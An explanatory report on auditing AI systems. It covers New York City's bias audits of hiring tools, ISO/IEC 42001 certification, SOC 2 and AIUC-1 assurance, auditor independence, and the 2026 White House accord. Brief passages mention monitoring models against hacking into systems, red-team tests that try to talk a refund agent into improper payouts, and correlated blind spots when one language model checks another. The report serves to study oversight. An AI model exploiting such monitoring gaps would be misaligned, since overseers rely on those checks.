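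Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring software. One gives the software's score a weight of 40% and two interviewers' scores 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the software 30% and each interviewer 35%, so it doesn't, even though the software's score could still decide many close cases. Wright and colleagues also point out that identical models can have different legal status depending on how each employer describes its process. That description may be wrong, because an employer can sincerely call the score one factor among several while its recruiters rarely look past the first page of results.

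The law does not cover some uses of hiring software. An employer can, without an audit, use software to search a bank of résumés and invite people to apply, because the law protects only people who have applied for a specific position. People the software never invites have no right to a notice either.

The employer makes all these judgements itself, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that Groves and colleagues studied the public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying helped shape the definition of a covered tool. Groves and colleagues also linked lobbying to the law's omission of characteristics other than race and sex, such as disability, age and pregnancy.

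### Few employers published anything

Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to act as job seekers and look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that its lawyers advised it not to publish, or have posted one where the students didn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" to mean that the public can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

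Regulators often let companies judge whether a rule applies to them, but that works badly for New York City's law, which relies on publicity. Job seekers are supposed to avoid employers with biased tools, which should push employers towards fairer ones, but an applicant can't compare an employer that published an audit with 20 others that published nothing.

Employers' discretion also makes the published results hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the students' sample were above 0.8. Most of the tools may have had small disparities, but employers with bad results also had the most to gain from deciding that the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the pattern.

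### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues did the most complete study of the audits themselves. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group. The team published its data and code so others can check the results. They searched for 18 months because the city keeps no public collection of audits and employers post them in many different places. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so anyone who hadn't saved a copy lost access to the old results.

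By early November 2024, researchers had collected 44 audit reports from 31 organisations, including vendors as well as employers. At least 11 auditors had produced the reports. The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but the comparison is only suggestive because such software doesn't always score or rank people.

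A report can contain several audits, each covering one tool and job, and an audit contains many impact ratios. The 44 reports contained 116 audits. It is easy to mix up the three units when quoting the results:

| Finding | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used data from real applicants | Reports | 75% |
| Used test data | Reports | 16% |
| Type of data unclear | Reports | 9% |
| At least one ratio below 0.8 | Audits | 53% |
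| At least one ratio above 1 | Audits | 54% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | Audits | 83% |
| Date of first use not found | Audits | 86% |
| Job or position not found | Audits | 62% |

The 53% figure can be consistent with the 96% of ratios above 0.8 in the students' sample, and it doesn't necessarily mean that half the tools were biased, because one audit can include many ratios. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and the 14 combinations has 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of audits would have at least one low ratio (1 − 0.96²³).

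Gerchick and colleagues also treated the ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined as separate sets of results. Only 23% of these sets had a ratio below 0.8, and none of those were for sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern. The law doesn't require significance tests, and without them it is hard to tell how many of the low ratios reflect real racial disparities and how many are due to chance in small groups.

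### Ratios above 1

The city requires auditors to calculate impact ratios by dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so a correctly calculated ratio can't be above 1. More than half the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Most of these audits were by DCI Consulting Group, which audited tools from the vendor HireVue for employers including JetBlue and Pfizer. Because of how DCI combined its data, it sometimes divided by the rate of a group other than the most selected one. In another audit, the auditor appeared to use the highest rate among only those groups that made up more than 2% of the data.

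The choice of comparison group can change a result. Suppose the tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of a large group and 45% of a third group. The third group's ratio is 0.75 when compared with the small group and 0.90 when compared with the large one. The city's rules describe the first comparison, though there is a good argument for the second, since the small group's rate may be a fluke.

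DCI's audits also contained what Gerchick and colleagues call "silent duplicates", identical results that appear more than once without explanation. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to include some of the same underlying analyses. This may be legitimate, because the law allows auditors to pool data from several employers. But it means the 116 audits are not all independent evidence, and one auditor's habits can strongly affect a figure such as the 54%.

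### Whose data did the auditor use?

Pooling data from several employers makes it hard to learn about any one of them from an audit. Under the city's guidance, an employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The other employers may have hired for different jobs. A bank that supplied 200 of 100,000 records can post an audit that shows almost nothing about its own applicants, and readers usually can't tell how much of the data came from the bank.

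Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data. The city sets no standards for test data, although the summary must explain where it came from. Seven of the 44 reports used it. Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had made up applicants' scores with a random-number function. In a large sample, random scores produce ratios near 1 however biased the tool is. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

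Test data can be useful when the auditor runs it through the tool, as in the paired tests of language models. A reader of a New York audit should check how the auditor made the data and whether the tool itself produced the scores.

Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said they had trouble getting the data they needed, according to Gerchick and colleagues. The auditors also worried that the law's loose wording would let bad actors choose favourable data or comply in ways that defeated the law's purpose. The data were hard to get partly because the law puts the duty on employers, while vendors usually hold the model and its training data. Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to either.

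### What missing data can do to a ratio

Most audits left out some applicants because their race or sex was unknown, and several left out far more people than they included. Applicants may have declined to answer, or the employer may never have asked. The city doesn't let auditors guess the missing data from names or estimate it with software, which avoids one source of error but limits auditors to what applicants chose to disclose.

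Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, then:

s ÷ (a + x) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

The lower limit assumes that everyone in the unknown category belonged to this group and that the tool rejected them all. The upper limit assumes that the tool selected them all.

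Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. The reported ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule. If all 50 unknown applicants were women, the true selection rate for women could be as low as 40 ÷ 150 = 0.27 or as high as 90 ÷ 150 = 0.60. Dividing by the men's rate gives a ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. At the upper limit, women would have the higher selection rate, so the ratio for men would be 0.83.

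It is unlikely that all the unknown applicants come from one group. The researchers therefore also tried assuming that they have the same mix of groups as everyone else, which in this example makes 25 of them women:

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Ratio against a top rate of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All are women | 0.27–0.60 | 0.53–1.20 |
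| Half are women | 0.32–0.52 | 0.64–1.04 |

Among the ratios for which an audit disclosed the number of missing people, 70% could have been below 0.8 if all the missing people belonged to one group, and 28% if they had the same mix of groups as the people who gave their details. Gerchick and colleagues preferred the first approach because it assumes the least about who is missing, and because earlier research suggested that people who withhold their details are unlikely to resemble those who give them.

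Both figures show how often an audit can't rule out a low ratio, not how many tools are biased. They include ratios that were already below 0.8 and use the worst case, in which the tool rejected every missing member of the group. For very small groups, an audit can rule out almost nothing. If a tool selected two of five Native Hawaiian applicants and the race of 50 other applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 4% to 95%.

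Auditors could narrow these ranges by using the number of unknown applicants the tool selected, which they often have. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing this number, but the law doesn't require it. If the tool selected 20 of the 50 unknown applicants in the example, the women's selection rate must be between 40 ÷ 130 = 0.31 and 60 ÷ 120 = 0.50. With the men's rate fixed at 0.50, the ratio is between 0.62 and 1.0.

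The men's rate may also vary, though, because some of the unknown applicants could be men. If the 20 unknown applicants who were selected were all men and the 30 who were rejected were all women, the men's rate would rise to 0.58 and the ratio would fall to 0.53, about where it was before. A careful auditor should let both rates vary when calculating the range.

### Groups that the auditor can leave out

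An auditor may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This often excludes American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Groups that combine race and sex are especially likely to fall below this threshold. If a racial group makes up 3% of applicants and is evenly divided by sex, the auditor must report a ratio for the whole group but can omit the ratios for its men and women, who each make up 1.5%.

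The 2% rule is meant for groups too small to give a reliable result, but a percentage is a poor way to identify them. In a sample of 10,000, a group of 180 people is below the limit, so the auditor could leave out its ratio even if the tool selected 15% of the group and 30% of everyone else. A significance test on that difference would give a *z* of about 4.4, making chance a very unlikely explanation. In a sample of 100, however, the auditor would have to report a ratio for a group of two. It would be better to set a minimum number of people and publish the raw counts for every group below it.

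### "Passed" and green

Some auditors and vendors added their own verdicts. One dashboard showed green for every result of an audit that used only test data. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't seem to give the number of applicants in each group.

One auditor declared that tools had "passed" various standards even when race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had recorded a fail. The passage doesn't name the auditor, but both examples it cites are BABL AI's audits of a candidate-matching tool from the vendor Eightfold. The lack of published fails makes a published pass less informative, but it doesn't show that the firm passes everyone. BABL AI's method allows for a fail, and its clients may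 have fixed their tools before the final report or kept a failing result to themselves.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the bias audit law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective".

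The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. It received two, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report. One reason may be that complaints often didn't reach the department enforcing the law. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, 75% never got there. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They write for DCI, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account is more detailed than the law firms' summaries.

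Even with a working hotline, few applicants would have enough information to complain. In its guidance, the city asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but employers don't have to put the name in their notices. An applicant who never got a notice probably doesn't know the employer used a tool.

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The Comptroller didn't describe any of the violations as confirmed, and one company could account for several of them.

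The department's procedure explains at least part of the gap. Its staff had a formal workbook for these reviews and could get help from the city's technology office, but according to DLA Piper they used neither when deciding whether a company had broken the rules. The choice of companies was also a weakness. Timko and Schmidt say the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the ACLU. Every listed company had at least tried to comply, so even a perfect review would have missed employers that used a covered tool but published no audit.

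The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track cases, get technical help with reviewing audits and clarify how to file a complaint. It also promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, which would be useful because Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

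The city declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them. It also wouldn't commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it might look at some. Its argument about the lack of evidence is weak because a department that waits for complaints, and whose hotline loses most of them, will see little evidence of non-compliance however common it is.

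Sources disagree about whether the city could have done more. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that it may act without a complaint but rarely does. The law lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and doesn't require a complaint first. But the department can't require employers to disclose which tools they use, so it would still have trouble knowing which employers to investigate.

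To fix this, Gerchick and colleagues suggest that the city require employers to register an audit before they use a covered tool, and keep every audit in one public place. An official could then check a list of employers. Registration wouldn't catch an employer that wrongly decides it isn't covered, so the city would also need a broader definition or occasional inspections.

### What changed in 2026

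The city gained new leadership and more resources for enforcement, but the main duties in Local Law 144 appear to have stayed the same. Some websites mention an unconfirmed amendment to the rules in June 2026. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), a legal overview from late August, describes the same annual audit, public summary and notice, and mentions no amendment.

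New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which may be confused with Local Law 144, orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. It uses Local Law 144's definition of a covered tool but doesn't change what private employers must do. The council passed it in December 2025, and it became law in January without the mayor's signature.

In May, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office within the department that enforces the law. Hoodline reports that the office would take complaints through an online portal, run public outreach and recommend enforcement action. The office could help with the misdirected calls, but applicants would still need to know that an employer had used a tool on them.

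The department may change more than the law. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, says the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities, along with others such as pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Law firms benefit from making enforcement sound imminent, but the extra staff at least weaken the city's earlier argument that it lacked the resources to look for violations.

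Other states have taken different approaches. Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and requires them to tell employees when they use it, although the state has postponed its detailed rules. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires no bias audit, according to Cunningham and Witt. Employers there will have to give applicants and employees a written notice that includes the tool's trade name, which would make it easier to complain about a particular tool. If someone sues, a court may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. Employers will therefore have a reason to pay for an audit, but the law won't require them to publish unfavorable results.

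## What do certificates and assurance reports attest, and how independent are their authors?

New York's audits each cover the results of a hiring tool. Vendors also show buyers certificates and accountants' reports, most of which concern how a company is run. On their websites, vendors tend to show all of these only as badges. A buyer who wants to rely on one needs to know what its author examined and whether that author was free to reach a different conclusion.

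### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation governs its AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, such as documenting where a system's data came from. The organisation decides which controls apply to it and must justify leaving any out.

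The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio, and the certifier doesn't test the AI systems themselves. A vendor with a biased hiring tool can therefore qualify, as it can for a maturity rating. The certificate still has some value to the vendor's customers, because a certifier should object if the vendor found the bias and ignored it.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, governs the certifiers. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, and covers the knowledge of AI that an audit team needs, how much time an audit should take, and impartiality. An accreditation body such as UKAS can check a certifier against both sets of rules. Accreditation is voluntary in most places, so a firm without it can still issue certificates. Buyers should therefore look for the accreditation body's mark as well as the certifier's.

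### One certificate from application to expiry

Suppose a vendor of recruitment software applies for certification. It first proposes a scope, such as "development of recruitment software at the Leeds office", which would leave out its customer-service chatbot and an office abroad where staff label training data. The certifier has to make sure the wording isn't misleading, but the vendor can legitimately choose a narrow scope. The scope appears on the certificate, so someone who sees only the certification logo won't know what was left out.

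The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors read the vendor's documents and judge whether the vendor is ready. In the second, they interview staff and examine records to see whether people do what the documents describe.

They can't examine everything, so they take samples. Suppose the scope includes 40 AI systems, and the vendor never assessed the impact of four of them. If the auditors pick five systems at random, the chance that they pick none of those four is:

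(36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 57%

The auditors could do better by choosing the five riskiest systems instead of five at random, if the vendor's own list of risks is reliable. Under the general rules, the certifier must warn the client in the audit report that its conclusions rest on a sample, but the public rarely sees that report.

The auditors then grade each failure to meet the standard, called a nonconformity. It is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can do its job, for example because the vendor has no working process for impact assessments. Other failures, such as a missing signature on one assessment, are minor. The vendor must fix major nonconformities before it gets the certificate, but for minor ones it needs only a plan that the certifier accepts. A vendor can therefore be certified with unfixed faults that only it and the certifier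 know about. Someone at the certifier who didn't take part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate.

The certificate lasts up to three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which is shorter than the original audit and covers only parts of the system. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if it finds serious problems. To renew the certificate, the vendor must pass a fuller recertification audit before it expires.

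The rules also limit how the vendor may advertise its certificate:

| What the vendor may not do | Why |
|---|---|
| Call its hiring tool "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" | The certificate covers the management system, not a product |
| Put the certification mark on the tool or its packaging | Buyers would think the certifier had approved the tool |
| Imply that the chatbot is covered | The chatbot is outside the scope |
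| Keep advertising the certificate after it lapses or the certifier withdraws it | The vendor no longer holds it |
| Say that ISO certified it | ISO writes standards and certifies nobody |
| Present the certificate as proof that the tool complies with the EU AI Act | It doesn't replace the Act's own conformity assessment |

It would be accurate to say that a named body has certified that the vendor's management system for developing recruitment software in Leeds meets ISO/IEC 42001.

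### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants usually assess someone else's statement against stated criteria and issue a conclusion, rather than a certificate, at one of two levels of assurance.

With reasonable assurance, the accountant does enough work to write that "in our opinion" the statement is fairly stated in all material respects. Financial audits provide this level of assurance, which is high but not absolute. With limited assurance, the accountant does less work and writes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. A hurried reader can easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

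Suppose a bank states that it reviewed all 50 of its credit models for bias in 2026, but it reviewed only 45. For limited assurance, an accountant might interview the head of model risk, read the register of models and follow up anything odd. If the register has a tick next to all 50, the accountant could easily miss the five missing reviews. For reasonable assurance, the accountant would also ask for the review files for a sample of the ticked models, compare the dates and perhaps repeat some of the calculations.

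Even at the higher level of assurance, the accountant is assessing the bank's statement. If the bank says only that it *reviewed* its models, the accountant can agree without forming any view on whether the models are biased. The criteria for a review also matter. If a ten-minute conversation counts as one, the statement that every model was reviewed is nearly useless, even if true.

### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

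A SOC 2 is the accountants' report that software buyers see most often. It comes from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and covers the controls of a company that provides a service to others, such as storing their data. Every SOC 2 covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning whether the system processes data completely and accurately. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

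A Type 2 report is more informative than an ISO certificate because it lists what the accountant tested and which tests failed. It is usually confidential, so the vendor's customers may read it but the people the tool scores may not. Vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified", but there is no SOC 2 certificate. The report gives the accountant's opinion, which can be unfavourable.

A SOC 2 report has little to do with whether an AI system behaves well. A vendor can get a clean report for promptly closing former employees' accounts and testing its backups, even if its chatbot gives customers dangerous advice. The processing integrity category comes closest to covering the system's behavior, but it is optional and depends on what the vendor has promised its customers.

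AIUC-1 is meant to fill this gap for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, such as issuing refunds. The standard comes from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also arranges insurance for such agents. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes it as combining established assurance practices with quarterly technical tests of the agents. For a refund agent, the SOC 2 examiner might check that only authorised staff can change its instructions. A technical tester would try to persuade the agent to refund something the customer never bought.

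That is an improvement, and buyers should prefer it to a SOC 2 alone. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of *business* risk from AI systems and agents. An agent that pays out too many refunds is an obvious business risk, but one that wrongly refuses refunds to customers who write poor English may cost the business very little.

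| Product | What the author examines | What the author concludes | Does the author test the AI's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's management system | It meets the standard | No |
| Limited assurance report | A company's statement | Nothing found to suggest it is materially wrong | Seldom |
| Reasonable assurance report | A company's statement | It is fairly stated | Only if the statement is about behaviour |
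| SOC 2 Type 2 report | A service company's controls over a period | The controls were well designed and worked, apart from any listed exceptions | Rarely |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Controls around an AI agent, and the agent itself | The agent meets AIUC-1 | Yes |

### What the client controls

For nearly all of these products, the client chooses and pays the auditor. It may also set the scope and buy advice from the same firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that companies developing the most advanced models usually give assessors access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Those companies can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Sellers of hiring tools and chatbots have at least as much influence over their assessments, because fewer people are watching them.

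An auditor can please a client without lying, by accepting a narrow scope, calling a major nonconformity minor, or taking the client's word on a point it would otherwise check. In Desai's example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, tests what it was asked to test and issues a favourable report. Customers may mistake the report for approval of the whole system. If the evaluator also helped design the controls, it was assessing its own work.

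A client can also shop around for a favourable result. If a borderline tool has a 40% chance of passing with any one auditor, and the auditors' judgements are independent, a vendor that quietly tries three auditors and publishes only the best result has a 1 − 0.6³ = 78% chance of a pass, even if every auditor is honest. When clients shop around by asking for quotes, auditors learn that strict ones lose business. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

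### The safeguards on offer

The general certification rules already bar certifiers from selling advice on management systems. A certifier that has carried out a client's internal audits must also wait at least two years before certifying that client. Accountants have similar rules about reviewing their own work. Specialist AI auditors often have only the rules they set for themselves, though some places, such as New York City, impose some by law.

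Brundage and colleagues make the fullest set of proposals. They focus on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, but most of their safeguards would also suit a hiring tool. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI, including two at AIUC, so they could gain from a bigger market, though they would also be subject to the proposed restrictions.

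| Safeguard | What it deals with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of all financial relationships | Readers don't know that the auditor depends on the client | The auditor still depends on the client |
| Standard terms of engagement | Clients shop for a favourable auditor | Auditors can still be lenient within the terms |
| Cooling-off periods between working for an auditor and for a developer, in both directions | Staff go easy on a future employer or a former one | The firm still wants the client's business next year |
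| Accreditation that an outside body can revoke | Incompetent or biased auditors stay in business | Somebody has to inspect their work |
| Payment that doesn't come from the client | Auditors depend on the client for money | Whoever pays may have interests too |

They propose an "auditor of auditors" to handle accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The new body would be a non-profit with power to revoke accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. They are less definite about payment, and ask for alternatives to be "urgently explored".

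They also want each audit to carry one of four AI Assurance Levels. The accountants' two levels depend mainly on how much work the auditor did. The new levels also depend on how much the auditor had to take on trust and how much of the company the audit covered. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The next level requires more access to non-public information and a broader look at the company. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet do audits at the top two levels, for both technical and organisational reasons. A hiring-tool audit based on the vendor's own spreadsheets would rank near the bottom, and it would help buyers if reports had to state the level.

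Taking the appointment of assessors away from the client also has risks, because governments have interests too. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report, found that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Independence in three parts

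Most rules treat an auditor as either independent or not. The UK's risk-management toolkit, for example, suggests testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't specify how independent they must be, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out. They propose grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects for audits of AI agents, including audits where another agent does some of the checking.

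Two of the scales, simplified, are:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | How far can a reader trust the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team reviews itself | It is only the agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team with the same bosses | The agent couldn't alter it, but the company running the agent could |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the client pays | Nobody could alter it unnoticed once it was recorded, but it could have been false from the start |
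| 3 | Someone other than the client appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access | Nobody could have faked it even before it was recorded |

The third scale gives a higher grade the fewer technical components the auditor shares with the client. An auditor that uses a language model to check decisions made by the same model is likely to have the same blind spots. An important check gets the top grade if a person repeats it by hand.

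Shared blind spots matter more than one might expect. If two reviewers each miss a fault with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

Chance that both miss it = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose the client's own checks and the auditor's checks each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. That share rises to 12% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% if both always miss the same faults. In that last case, the audit catches no faults that the client's checks missed.

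Hiring more auditors of the same kind doesn't help much. If *n* auditors' opinions have a correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.5, nine auditors are equivalent to 1.8, and adding more never brings the total above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to roughly two independent votes, so switching to a different company's model may not be enough either. Their headline figure, that a conventional internal audit of an agent finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, comes from a calculation with assumed values, not from a real audit.

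The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. In an ordinary commercial audit, an accredited outside firm that the client pays gets a 2 for control. If it works from files that the client compiled, it can get no more than a 1 for evidence, because the client could have changed them. Its overall grade is therefore at most 1, the same as for an internal team in another department. The firm may still be much better at the job than that team, which is a reason to publish all three grades.

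The evidence grade is the one most auditors could improve quickly. Evidence that nobody could have faked needs special hardware, but an auditor can at least extract the hiring records itself instead of accepting a spreadsheet. It should also record which population the data came from, whether the extraction finished and what it left out. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention an automated check of web pages in which 74 readings were cut off at the tool's size limit. A digital signature on such a reading would prove only that nobody had altered the part that was read.

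None of the grades measures whether the audit's questions were sensible, so a badly designed audit can still earn a perfect 3, a result they call "well-attested irrelevance".

### The White House accord

The most prominent promise of independent audits is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaves nearly all of this undefined. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a two-page document that creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

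The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives almost in full, commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
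2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies added that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, and that they would carry them out regardless.

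The board committee is a good idea, borrowed in effect from financial auditing, because it gives the auditor someone to report to other than the managers whose work it judges. The third layer is weaker because the test is whether controls work "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A company with modest controls that work could get a better report than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail. A SOC 2 has a similar weakness, but the accountant at least applies criteria that the company didn't write.

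The accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, and this is Desai's main objection to it. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent checks on quality. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and rules of this kind would favour firms like hers over newcomers.

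On 3 December the six companies agreed on dates, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, which it owns. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is thus a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably check against. The companies also "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee by the end of January. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which describes the accord as "nonbinding".

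In the meantime each company can interpret "independent" for itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, along with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. METR's team will have access similar to an employee's and will publish the results of its risk assessments, which is more than most commercial clients allow. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

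The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a stricter test. Evaluators should have full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture would have trouble meeting the last condition, because in December 2025 it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to bring the company's models to business customers. Different people at Accenture may do the two kinds of work, but the condition makes no exception for that. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight at all.

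### What the states did in 2026

Some American states have gone further than the accord. The list below is based on *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 summary by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of the measures.

| Measure | What it does | Does it deal with who may audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, keeping records and publication | Requires independence; the summary mentions no licence |
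| California SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for outside verifiers | Yes, once the standards exist |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors | Yes; nobody unregistered may offer or conduct an AI audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Has a state commission study licensing for outside auditors and recommend legislation | Not yet; a bill could follow in early 2027 |

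A developer in Illinois must buy an audit every year, even though auditors have no agreed qualifications, which was also the problem with New York City's audits of hiring tools. California has started with the auditors rather than with a requirement to buy audits.

California's register could affect ordinary commercial assessors the most, because it applies to AI audits in general, not only audits of frontier models. If the state provides inspectors, a register gives it a list of firms to inspect and a way to remove bad ones, but being listed doesn't show that an auditor is any good.

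The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. This is another reason that setting standards for auditors will be difficult.

### Financial auditors are paid by their clients too

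Sellers of AI audits can answer complaints about taking fees from the companies they audit by pointing out that companies also pay their financial auditors, and investors rely on those audits. The Transparency Coalition makes this comparison and adds that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, as it did Arthur Andersen, which had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron.

In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen had a valuable reputation to lose, but it still approved the accounts. Congress evidently didn't think reputation was enough, because it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002.

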